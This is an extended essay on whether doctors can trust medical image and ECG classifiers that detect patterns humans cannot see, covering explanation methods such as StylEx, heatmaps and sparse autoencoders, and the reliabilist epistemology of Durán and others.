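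Doctors most need an explanation when they cannot see the pattern themselves, which is also when they are least able to notice a bad one. Suppose a heatmap highlights the optic disc for a network that predicts sex from retinal photographs. The network might be using the disc's shape, the colour of the tissue around it or the way the camera's flash reflects from it. An ophthalmologist who sees no difference between male and female discs cannot tell which of these it is using, or whether the map is highlighting the wrong place. The map will probably look reasonable either way, because the disc is an obviously important part of the eye.

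Editing an image can give more information than highlighting parts of it. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) used StylEx, a system that trains an image generator to produce realistic pictures that get the same answers from the classifier as the originals. They then adjusted the generator's internal settings one at a time, found those that most changed the classifier's answer, and showed a panel of experts the same picture with each of those settings increased or decreased.

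For cataracts, which doctors can see, StylEx picked out the spokes in the lens that doctors already use for diagnosis. For low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, it showed that adding eyeliner to photographs of the outside of the eye raised the predicted risk. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and eyeliner also raised the network's score for "female", so the panel suspected that the network was using eyeliner as a shortcut. A heatmap would have highlighted the edge of the eyelid, which also contains glands that diabetes may affect, so it would not have shown whether the pattern came from the eyeliner or the glands.

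When StylEx made the vessels of the choroid (the layer behind the retina) more visible in retinal photographs, the classifier's score for "male" rose. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel proposed that men and women in this collection might differ in short-sightedness or in the pigment of the eye. People may therefore be able to name a property that affects a classifier's score and still not know what it means.

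StylEx also produced edits that the experts could see but could not clearly describe or explain. An edit may also contain changes they cannot see, because the generator learns to preserve whatever affects the classifier, including features like the invisible alterations in Ilyas's experiments. The vessels' greater visibility might therefore be only part of what changed the score. To test this, researchers could make the same change to the vessels with a separate program and check whether the classifier responds the same way.

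### If the explanation is opaque too

StylEx's generator is itself a neural network that nobody can follow. Durán and Jongsma argue that this is a general problem with attempts to make black boxes transparent. A program that interprets a skin cancer classifier, for example, might show how a mole's size, shape and colour led to the diagnosis. Anyone who believes this explanation needs a reason to think that it describes the classifier correctly, and an attractive heatmap or decision tree is not a reason. The program might have left out variables that matter or grouped the cases in a biased way. Anyone who answers that the program is itself transparent has to show this too. A second program that interpreted the first would need the same justification, and so on without end.

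The regress starts only if trusting P requires seeing how it works. Researchers could instead validate P without following its computation, as they validate a classifier. They could add a small mark to every positive X-ray in a training set, train a network, and confirm that the network's accuracy collapses without the mark. They could then count how often P highlights the mark.

Durán and Jongsma cannot easily reject this answer. Their computational reliabilism holds that outside evidence of reliability can justify belief in A's results, and if so, it can also justify belief in P's. They also write that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that reliability does not require transparency.

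The argument also applies to some programs more than others. An occlusion program covers part of an image, runs the network again and subtracts one score from the other. Anyone can understand these steps, and the result correctly measures how much the score changed. The doubtful step is a person's inference about why it changed.

Outside validation of explanation methods works less well for hidden patterns, because researchers know the correct explanation only for features they can see or have planted. A method that reliably finds a mark on an X-ray might miss a hundred faint cues spread across a retinal image. Adebayo's group found in a 2022 study, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, that post hoc explanations may not detect spurious correlations that users do not already know about. Validating explanation methods does not lead to an infinite regress, but there is very little evidence that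 they work for hidden patterns.

### Interpretable models and the "false hope" of explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation completely faithful to the original model would compute the same thing and make the model unnecessary.

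An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, but it can still be true, as "Covering the optic disc changes the score" is. Rudin's point applies more strongly to a simple set of rules meant to stand in for the network. If the rules agree with the network for 90% of patients, they misstate its output for the other 10%, and the doctor does not know which patients those are.

Rudin recommends models that people can understand from the start. *This actually looks like that* (2024) describes one such model, Proto-BagNet, for retinal cross-sections. It compares small patches of a scan with ten learned examples, five for each category, and bases its answer on the similarities. It detected drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, about as well as standard networks did. This shows that a model can be interpretable without losing much accuracy, at least when detecting drusen, which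 ophthalmologists can already see.

The design helps much less when people cannot see the pattern. If an ophthalmologist learns that a patch of a retinal photograph resembles a typical male patch but cannot see the resemblance, the ophthalmologist still does not know what the model uses. Delavari and colleagues describe a 2021 study that used a related design, BagNet, to predict sex from retinal photographs. The optic disc provided most of the evidence for "male" and the macula most of the evidence for "female", but the researchers could not say which features of these areas mattered.

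A model built only from measurements that people can name would avoid this problem. Yamashita's model, which used retinal measurements, is an example, but it was much less accurate than the best networks. For a hidden pattern, following Rudin's advice may mean accepting a less accurate test, which could be worthwhile if mistakes are harmful and hard to detect. The simpler model would still not show what the more accurate network had found.

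Other critics doubt that explanations help doctors at all. In the best-known version of this criticism, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current approaches a "false hope". As Hatherley and colleagues summarise the objection, an account of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is true. Boris Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they satisfy people's wish to understand without giving them real understanding. In one experiment, people reported about as much trust when given explanations with no content as when given genuine ones. In another, explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept a computer's answer without checking it.

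Hatherley and colleagues accept most of these findings but defend post hoc explanations as useful. They point out that human experts often explain their judgements in ways that do not match how they reached them, and that simplified scientific models can be useful even though they are false. Their best evidence is an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with the help of a classifier. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also had heatmaps, because they were more likely to follow the classifier when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce overreliance, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the computer's.

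The experiment is good evidence that an imperfect heatmap can help, but it involved lung lesions, which are visible. A radiologist can look at the area a heatmap highlights and see whether there is a lesion. If the pattern is hidden, the doctor can't see it in the highlighted area, so the heatmap doesn't help them decide when to overrule the classifier. The comparison with human experts has a similar weakness. A dermatologist's explanation may not describe their actual thinking, but a colleague can check whether the mole has the irregular border the dermatologist mentioned.

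### Fourteen hypotheses about the retina

In a 2023 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Delavari and colleagues mention the "false hope" criticism and propose a use for explanations that largely avoids it. They use a heatmap to generate ideas, then test those ideas without the heatmap.

Their network predicted sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.66 on a public collection and 0.73 on images from a Vancouver hospital. They made heatmaps with Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed in 2018. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly alters a photograph to raise the network's score for one sex. The "more male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, and the edges of the optic disc became sharper, while in the "more female" versions the disc faded.

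From these pictures, the researchers proposed that vessels and optic discs are more prominent in men. They turned this into 14 hypotheses about quantities that software could measure, such as the area of the disc or the number of vessel branches. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs. Ten passed by the usual standard, according to the paper's table, but the researchers left out one, on the vessel coverage of the macula, and tested the other nine on another 400 photographs. Five of the nine held up after a correction for multiple comparisons.

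| Difference in male eyes | Effect size in 100 photographs | Effect size in 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The effect sizes are differences between the male and female averages, measured in standard deviations. They all shrank in the second test. This is expected because results from small samples vary, so the hypotheses that pass tend to be those whose effects the sample exaggerates. The difference in optic disc size fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and was no longer significant. Without the second test, the researchers would have reported several differences that are absent or much smaller than they seemed.

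The evidence is weakest for the last two differences in the table. The published *p*-values correspond to one-sided tests, which are defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of each difference. With two-sided tests, only the first three differences would have been significant. The 500 photographs in the two tests also appear to have come from 367 people, and counting two photographs of one person as independent makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is.

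Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to the 26 ophthalmologists who had done no better than chance, using a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Their accuracy at picking the male retina from a pair rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, so they still chose wrongly for about one pair in three. The effect size was very large (*d* = 2.63) because it measures the average gain relative to the spread of the ophthalmologists' scores, which was fairly narrow. The 31 people with no expertise improved just as much, to 66.2%. In Dieck's quiz, where people judged single photographs, the average was 54%.

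The ophthalmologists may have learned more than the five differences. If the five were independent, the effect sizes from the 400 photographs would combine to √(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) = 0.55, and someone who used them perfectly would choose correctly in about 65% of pairs. Four of the five describe the same network of vessels, so they overlap and the true limit is probably lower. Yet the ophthalmologists did slightly better than this by eye. Perhaps the pairs were easier than the 400 photographs, or the ophthalmologists picked up other cues from the feedback. A comparison group that practised with feedback without seeing the presentation would have shown how much the five differences helped.

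This method does not require the heatmaps to be faithful. Anyone can test the hypothesis that men have more vessel branches by counting the branches, and the result does not depend on where the hypothesis came from. Guided Grad-CAM's failure in the 2018 tests therefore does not undermine the five differences. But finding those differences doesn't show that Guided Grad-CAM works, because ophthalmologists might have found as many real differences by proposing 14 hypotheses from their knowledge of anatomy, a possibility the researchers did not test.

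The study also doesn't show that the network uses the five differences. Men's and women's retinas may differ in many ways, and a network can reach an AUC of 0.73 with only some of them. Delavari and colleagues note that people did about as well as the network, and suggest that these people may have been able to "adopt all the knowledge leveraged from the CNN" (the network). But a person and a network can be equally accurate and rely on different features. To test whether the network uses the dark area around the optic disc, for example, researchers could lighten that area in photographs of men and see whether the score for "male" falls. Even if it fell, Google's far more accurate network might use something else.

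### Extracting concepts from inside a network

Heatmaps and feature visualisation leave people to guess what the network has learned. Some researchers have recently tried to extract it directly from the embedding, the list of numbers that a network calculates for each image. A single number in an embedding rarely corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise, because the network spreads each feature over many numbers.

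A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It is a second, smaller network that turns an embedding *h* into a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero for any one image, and then reconstructs the embedding from them. In a common version, training minimises

‖*h* − *Df*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ⱼ|,

where *D* is a table that converts the features back into an embedding. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. If the method works, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as fluid around the lungs.

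*MedSAE* (2025) applied this method to a network for chest X-rays and used MedGemma, a medical language model, to name the features. The best name, describing severe fluid in the lungs together with trapped air, had a detection accuracy of 0.82. The researchers say medical experts still need to check the results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ten features recovered 87.8% of the original embeddings' performance on other tasks. Another language model judged whether each feature matched a single concept.

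These scores measure how well the features preserve the network's information and how well their names fit. They are weaker evidence about patterns people have not recognised, because a language model can only suggest concepts that people have already described. It may label an unfamiliar feature with the name of the most similar known disease. The autoencoder and the language model are also black boxes, so a doctor needs outside evidence that their descriptions are right.

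In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide more of this evidence than the other two studies. They extracted 4,285 features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory tests, then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses one to four years later. That made 604,185 pairs of feature and diagnosis, of which about 30,000 would pass the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 by chance. They therefore divided the threshold by the number of pairs, which lowered it to about 0.00000008. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, which the researchers call concepts.

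Of these associations, 69.3% held up in new patients from the original institution and 74.3% held up at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 54.7% of those based on scans and reports held up. Many of the associations were familiar, such as signs of cirrhosis predicting liver cancer. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, body-mass index, smoking, alcohol use and ten related concepts, only 26.8% of the original associations remained significant. Most of the concepts' apparent predictive power therefore overlapped with other signs of illness.

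Some of the concepts that predicted disease were visible to radiologists on the scans but missing from their reports. One of them, labelled I76, predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers looked at the scans and saw severely swollen loops of bowel filled with fluid, which the reports did not consistently mention.

Another concept, I87, is a better candidate for a hidden pattern. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other concept, and 73 to 93 of these associations held up in each of the three new groups of patients. After adjustment, 52 remained. I87 was more common in people who had had their gallbladder removed, and to a lesser extent in those with cirrhosis, but neither explained its predictions. The researchers call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", meaning one related to the liver and bile ducts, and suggest it could be a previously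 unrecognised sign of disease.

I87 could also be a shortcut. The analysis adjusted for six patient characteristics, but not for the type of scanner or the reason for the scan. Hospitals at all three sites may scan very ill patients differently from healthier ones, and a feature that detected this difference would predict many diseases at every site. Researchers still do not know what I87 is, but sparse autoencoders have made it much easier to investigate. Researchers can now calculate it for any scan and check whether it varies with the scanner, the patient's position or a past operation.

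## Is a reliable record enough to justify believing the result?

Explanation methods have not yet shown what the most accurate retinal networks detect, so anyone who believes their answers has to rely on how often the networks have been right. Whether that is a good enough reason is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief.

### Reliabilism

Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time forms a true belief, but only by luck, and most philosophers would not call it knowledge. According to reliabilism, a theory Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, the belief lacks justification because of how it was formed. A belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Reading a working clock is such a process, even for someone who doesn't know how the clock works.

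Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted this theory to computer simulations, programs that imitate something such as an epidemic by calculating its behaviour step by step. They were responding to Humphreys's point about epistemic opacity. A mathematician can check every line of a proof, but nobody has the time or memory to check every step of a large simulation. If justification required this, nobody would be justified in believing the results. Durán and Formanek therefore drop the requirement and propose computational reliabilism, the rule that a person is justified in believing a result if the belief comes from a reliable simulation. Durán and Jongsma apply the same rule to medical AI.

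Durán and Formanek also claim that the next result from a reliable process is more likely to be right than the next result from an unreliable process that got lucky the first time. They borrow an illustration from Goldman, who compared processes to espresso machines. Suppose one machine makes a good cup 95% of the time and another 50% of the time, and each has just made a good cup. The first machine's next cup has a 95% chance of being good, and the second machine's has a 50% chance.

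That is true, but it doesn't help a customer who cannot tell which machine is on the counter. If the two machines were equally likely to begin with, one good cup raises the probability that the machine is the better one to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or 66%. Ten good cups in a row raise it to 99.8%.

Under traditional reliabilism, the customer's belief that the next cup will be good is justified if the machine is in fact reliable, even if the customer doesn't know that and nobody has tested the machine. Durán and Formanek think this is too lax for science, because it cannot explain why scientists test their methods. They also require researchers to be able to give reasons for thinking a process reliable, and the tests behind those reasons must be reliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing people at random. If the program's random numbers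 are not random, nobody should trust the results. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) therefore calls the theory a hybrid. It requires both a fact about the world, that the process is reliable, and reasons that people can give. Either requirement can be met without the other. A hospital might have an excellent classifier that nobody has tested properly, or impressive test results that came entirely from data leakage.

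### The chemotherapy example

Durán and Jongsma illustrate the theory with an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable and has given trustworthy results most of the time.

Dose-AI's reliability is hard to establish because each patient gets only one dose, and doctors never see what a different one would have done. Researchers could compare its doses with those of experienced oncologists, but this would measure agreement rather than correctness. A trial could show whether its doses work better on average. Reliability is easier to establish for predictions of a person's sex or the heart's pumping strength, because the reference standard gives an answer for each patient.

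Nobody can judge dose-AI by following its computation, so evidence of its reliability has to come from elsewhere. Durán and Formanek describe four sources, which Durán and Jongsma call reliability indicators: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of past implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma were writing about opaque algorithms in general, including those whose output a physician can check, but some of the indicators provide much weaker evidence when humans cannot detect the pattern.

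### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a program correctly solves its intended mathematical problem. Validation compares the program's results with measurements of the world. Verification matters a great deal in a weather simulation, because programmers start from known equations of physics and can test whether the program solves them accurately. No such equations describe how men's and women's retinas differ. Programmers can verify that a classifier's code loads the photographs and calculates the loss correctly, but a classifier with perfect code can still learn a shortcut, so most of the evidence for believing its results has to come from validation.

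Durán and Formanek take a three-part account of validation from the engineers William Oberkampf and Timothy Trucano. Researchers measure a model's accuracy, estimate how accurate it will be under the conditions in which people will use it, and decide whether that is good enough for the purpose. Medical researchers often do the first part well but leave the second to their readers. The four-site test of the ECG software for weak hearts, for instance, included only patients who had had a heart scan, not the general population.

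A record also has to be long enough. If a classifier makes no mistakes in *n* cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of people with a disease, researchers would have to test it on about 300 people with the disease and find no misses. If the disease affects 1% of the population, they would have to screen about 30,000 people to find that many. For a disease that appears ten years after the photograph, they would also have to wait ten years.

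### Robustness analysis

A simulation's result might be an artefact of one of its simplifying assumptions. To check, researchers build several models with different assumptions and see whether the results agree, then look for the shared structure that produces the agreement. Durán and Formanek describe how Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented each person individually, while the other divided the country into a grid and assumed that people within each area mixed evenly. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the second, 5 to 10% more of the population fell ill. The researchers could trace this difference to the assumption of even mixing.

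Researchers can easily train several classifiers and check whether they agree. Finding the structure responsible for their results is much harder, because inspecting the parameters does not reveal it. Agreement is weak evidence if the classifiers all learned from the same photographs, since they may have learned the same shortcut. Agreement among retinal networks trained on different collections, in different countries, is better evidence than agreement among any number of networks trained on UK Biobank.

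### Past implementations

This indicator covers the history of the methods as well as the record of the particular program. Programmers keep using techniques that have worked and abandon those that have failed. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, gives the example of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software led to overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. Competent programmers now know to avoid these mistakes.

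Neural networks have long been successful at recognising things that people can see, which is some reason to expect them to work on patterns that people can't see. But the pneumonia networks recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, and the COVID-19 networks responded to markers on the X-ray. People discovered those failures partly because they could see the markers.

Years of use in a clinic may also add less to a classifier's record than they seem to, because a result counts only if somebody later finds out the correct answer. Doctors have a reason to scan patients whom the software flags, although in the EAGLE trial only about half of those patients had an echocardiogram. They have less reason to scan the others, so they may never discover most of the cases the software misses. A dermatologist may notice a melanoma that a classifier called harmless, but a cardiologist will not notice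 a hidden ECG pattern that the software overlooked. The software could then be used for years without anyone measuring its sensitivity.

### Expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger indicators than expert knowledge, which they think is rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Jongsma are instead most interested in expert knowledge, because medicine depends heavily on it. They want the medical expert to remain at the centre of decisions.

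The earlier ranking seems right for a hidden pattern. An ophthalmologist can still help by choosing suitable patients, checking the labels and suggesting shortcuts to test for. But the ophthalmologist cannot do the most valuable thing an expert does for a skin cancer classifier, which is to look at a photograph and judge whether the classifier's answer is right. Durán and Formanek give the opposite example of climate science, where scarce data make long-range simulations hard to validate, so researchers rely more on experts' understanding of the physics. With a hidden pattern, experts understand little about the signal, so researchers have to rely on validation against the reference standard.

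This is a difficulty for Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* (2021), which says that physicians should at least be able to assess whether a system's outputs are reasonable. If the pattern is hidden, a physician can do this only by using other information. When an ECG classifier reports a weak heart, for example, the physician can consider the patient's age, symptoms and medical history. These show whether the result is plausible for this patient, but not whether the classifier has read the ECG correctly.

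### A classifier that is usually right can have mostly false alarms

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 people for a disease that affects 1% of them, and that its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| Result | People with the disease | People without it | Total | Share of results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Negative | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 | 99.9% |
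| All results | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 90% |

The classifier is right 90% of the time, so it seems to meet Durán and Jongsma's condition of giving trustworthy results most of the time. Yet a doctor who believes every positive result will be wrong 11 times out of 12. A program that printed "healthy" for everyone would be right 99% of the time but miss every case.

"Most of the time" therefore has to refer to the kind of result the doctor is looking at. By that standard, the classifier's negative results are very reliable and its positive results are very unreliable. Even the 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, because 99% of these people were healthy to begin with.

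A positive result can still justify a weaker belief. The odds of disease after a positive result are

odds before the test × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 99, and a positive result multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.3%. The doctor is justified in believing that the patient's risk has risen from 1% to about 8%, but not that the patient has the disease. If symptoms had already raised the risk to 10%, the same result would raise it to 50%. Without symptoms, a classifier with the same sensitivity would need a specificity above 99.1% for a positive result to be more likely true than false.

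If doctors can see the pattern, they can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose they examine the 1,080 people with positive results, dismiss 80% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the real cases. That leaves 81 real cases and 198 false alarms, so 29% of the remaining positive results are correct. If doctors cannot see the pattern, they have to use another test to sort the 1,080 results.

Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability should not be a property of the computer alone, because a person has to interpret its output before there is any belief to justify. In their example, a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may take this to mean that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. In the screening example, a doctor who knows how rare the disease is will conclude that the patient has an 8% chance of having it.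 Another doctor may see "positive" and "90% accurate" and conclude that the patient is probably ill. The classifier would then be part of a reliable process only when the first doctor uses it.

They also object that computational reliabilism leaves open how reliable a process has to be. They write that a process must at least produce more true beliefs than false ones, but that many uses require much more, with separate limits for false positives and false negatives. They think these limits should depend on what is morally at stake. The base-rate example supports separate limits, since the overall figure of 90% doesn't show how much the two error rates differ.

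### Which cases belong in the record?

Anyone who calculates a success rate has to decide which cases to count. For example, the model that predicted sex from UK Biobank photographs was 78.6% accurate on all the Moorfields photographs but 69.4% accurate on the ones showing eyes with foveal disease. A new Moorfields patient with foveal disease belongs to both groups, so a doctor needs to know which figure to use.

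The narrower group looks more relevant, but it contains fewer cases, so its success rate is less certain. If researchers keep narrowing the group by age, camera and diagnosis, they will eventually reach a single photograph, for which the model's success rate is either 0% or 100%. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right group the generality problem. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* illustrates it with someone looking at a computer. The person's belief results from vision, from vision under good conditions, and from vision under good conditions at that exact place and time. These processes may not be equally reliable, and reliabilists need to say which one determines whether the belief is justified.

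Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers AI systems that are reliable on the inputs they usually receive but unreliable over all possible inputs. He argues for measuring reliability over a narrower range of cases, based on what the person actually believes and how similar the other inputs are to the actual one. Reliability would then presumably be measured separately for beliefs that patients are ill and beliefs that they are healthy, as the base-rate example requires. A retinal classifier also wouldn't count as unreliable because it fails on photographs of cats.

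When humans cannot see the pattern a classifier uses, it is hard to decide whether a new case is similar to those in its record. Two retinal photographs may look the same to an ophthalmologist but differ in a way that affects the classifier's output. The ophthalmologist can describe the patient and the camera but might leave out the one difference that makes the record irrelevant. The best researchers can do is measure accuracy separately in many groups and see where it changes.

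*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) describes how a software module that worked well in the Ariane 4 rocket failed when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. The module stored horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently, the number was too large, and the rocket destroyed itself after about 37 seconds. Engineers could have prevented the failure by comparing the expected velocity with this limit, but nobody knows which quantity to compare for a classifier that detects a hidden pattern.

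Durán discusses the rocket in reply to Humphreys, who argues that a few serious errors can make a system unreliable even if they hardly change its success rate. For example, Humphreys thinks that if a face recognition program with an excellent record places an innocent person at a crime scene, that could justify calling the program unreliable. Durán replies that such errors occur because a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he sets out conditions under which people should suspend or revise their judgement of the program.

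Whether an error should reduce trust in a program seems to depend more on the error's cause than on its severity. If researchers already know that a program misidentifies one person in a thousand, they should expect an occasional misidentification. But if they find that the error happened because the program fails on people wearing masks, they have learned that its record does not apply to that group. When a hidden-pattern classifier makes a serious mistake, researchers may be unable to find the cause, so they will not know whether it was an occasional error they should expect or the first of many with the same cause.

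### Reliability can expire

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) accepts for the sake of argument that a reliable black box can justify belief, but points out that it may not stay reliable. Its example is a cancer classifier that has learned to treat doubtful scans as serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. This works while the factory is open. Five years later the factory shuts down and the extra risk disappears, but the classifier keeps treating these scans as serious. It now overestimates the severity of these patients' cancers, and some of the patients have unnecessary surgery.

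Such a change can be hard to notice. Suppose 60% of the doubtful scans from this area showed serious cancer while the factory was open, and 10% did after it closed. If the classifier calls them all serious, its accuracy for this group falls from 60% to 10%. But if the group makes up only 2% of all scans, overall accuracy falls by one percentage point. Someone who knew that the classifier used patients' addresses could check this group separately. If nobody knew, the hospital would have to keep checking the classifier's results against the reference standard in many different groups.

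Véliz and colleagues add that only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, can show that an algorithm is causing overtreatment. A biopsy can confirm a classifier's diagnosis of cancer, but once surgeons have removed the tumour, nobody can check a prediction that it would have harmed the patient. A trial would assign some patients or doctors to use the algorithm and others not to, then compare what happened to the two groups. It could show that the algorithm led to more operations without improving patients' health, though not which individual operations were unnecessary.

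Durán and Jongsma reply to the commentaries that computational reliabilism is not a fixed list of indicators. People can add indicators, rank them, and give them different degrees of trust. Randomised trials could become another indicator, and regular retesting could deal with records that go out of date. This answers the complaint that the original list was too short, but it makes the theory less informative. If any useful evidence can become an indicator, the theory requires only that belief rest on good evidence of reliability, and someone else has to decide how much is enough.

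Véliz and colleagues also ask about Durán and Jongsma's statement that transparency is necessary. The response does not explain this statement, and calls computational reliabilism "a genuine alternative to transparency" that does not require opening the algorithm. The most sensible reading is that knowing something about how a model works can add to the evidence for its reliability, but is not essential.

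### Uncertainty and design choices

An average success rate does not show that some cases are much harder than others. In another commentary, the philosopher Thomas Grote suggested uncertainty quantification, in which the system estimates how likely each of its answers is to be wrong. Durán and Jongsma accept this as a possible indicator and report Grote's view that it is not enough by itself.

A confidence score for each result would be especially useful for patterns that doctors cannot see. A dermatologist can often see that a photograph is blurred or that a mole is unusual, and will then trust the classifier less. A doctor who cannot see the pattern has no such warning. The classifier for skin-tissue slides was much more accurate on the slides where its confidence was high. If a system behaves like this, a doctor could be justified in believing its confident answers and not the others.

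The estimates of uncertainty need a record too. If a classifier gives each patient in a group an 80% chance of disease, about 80% of the group should have it. Researchers can check this on ordinary test data, but the estimates may be wrong on unfamiliar images, where doctors need them most. When two of D'Amour's diabetic retinopathy networks gave very different probabilities for photographs from a new camera, at least one network's estimates must have been badly wrong.

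Another proposal, called design publicity, is that developers publish their design choices. They would disclose the system's goals and values, how they turned those goals into a working program, how well it performs, what kinds of errors it makes, and whether its answers stay consistent after retraining. For a skin cancer classifier, they might state which ethnic groups and lighting conditions the training photographs covered. They might also show patients how earlier versions classified the same mole.

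Publishing these choices would help outsiders judge whether the classifier's record applies to their own patients, though it would not reveal the hidden pattern. It would also help meet the requirement that somebody be able to give reasons for trusting the classifier. Most doctors will never run a validation study, so they have to rely on other people's tests. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that institutions usually have to divide up the work, so that a doctor's reasons include the fact that competent, independent people have checked the system.

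### The comparison with drugs

Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. In 2019, the bioethicist Alex John London cited this practice to argue that medicine should worry less about explaining AI and more about testing it. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, quote his view that "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits is the most important task". London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often fragmentary, and that patients suffer when people demand explanations at the expense of testing.

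Véliz and colleagues give the example of aspirin, which people used for many years before anyone understood how it worked. They point out that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change how they work when they receive new data, and that the way an algorithm works depends on the people who build it, whereas the way aspirin works is a fact of nature. Developers can remove the first difference by fixing the algorithm's parameters before testing and not changing them afterwards. The second matters because developers could have chosen a more understandable design, so they owe some explanation of why they did not.

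The evidence for drugs is also different, because researchers compare the health of people who take a drug with that of people who don't. A high AUC shows only that a classifier can separate two groups. London's comparison therefore works best for classifiers tested in randomised trials, such as the ECG software, and gives much less support to those tested only on stored photographs.

Theunissen and Browning report other criticisms. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens object that machine learning finds correlations without identifying causes, and that systems nobody can interpret could weaken patients' trust in doctors. Rudin proposes that developers use interpretable models instead, but London replies that these often take far longer to train. Ravit Dotan observes that a model that is less accurate on its training data may be much more accurate on new data, so a single accuracy score is not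 enough to choose between models.

Theunissen and Browning consider computational reliabilism essential for developing good systems, but think it gives too little weight to conditions in the clinic. Their example is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit and centred photographs. In real clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre. The system did much worse on these or could not read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses. A classifier that gave a confident answer about a hidden pattern in every blurred photograph would have caused less trouble, but it might have been more dangerous because the nurses could not have told that something was wrong.

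An accurate record can also mislead doctors about what they are entitled to believe. Theunissen and Browning discuss a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for people with asthma than for other patients. Doctors found this absurd because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The network may have been right about the patients in its data, who had received different care because of their asthma. Its record justified believing that such patients usually survive when they get that care, but not that they would survive without it. Doctors would have had no reason to object if the prediction had depended on a hidden pattern instead of asthma.

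### Why accuracy alone is not enough

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends his theory from simulations to machine learning and requires considerably more than a good record. He writes that reliability depends on a system's propensity to give true answers over an appropriate range of cases, not merely on its past success. A record is evidence of this propensity, just as a long run of heads is evidence that a coin is biased.

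He now groups the indicators into three types. The first concerns technical performance, such as accuracy, data handling and error rates. The second concerns science, including expert knowledge and whether a system's categories fit established theories. The third is social and covers the debates in which other researchers try to replicate a result, criticise it and decide whether to accept it. He describes the first two as necessary but not sufficient, so on this version of the theory a record of accurate answers is not enough to justify belief.

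Durán's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. Its AUC was 0.954. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, but by the bell-curve formula it corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%. The accuracy stayed high when Wu and Zhang changed the network's design, and fell to 48% when they randomly shuffled the labels and retrained it. They concluded that they had found a law about the faces of non-criminals.

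These tests show that the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that the difference had anything to do with criminality. Durán argues that the network was "just a bunch of data analysis", with no connection to what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and courts, so there is little reason to expect it to be visible in a person's face.

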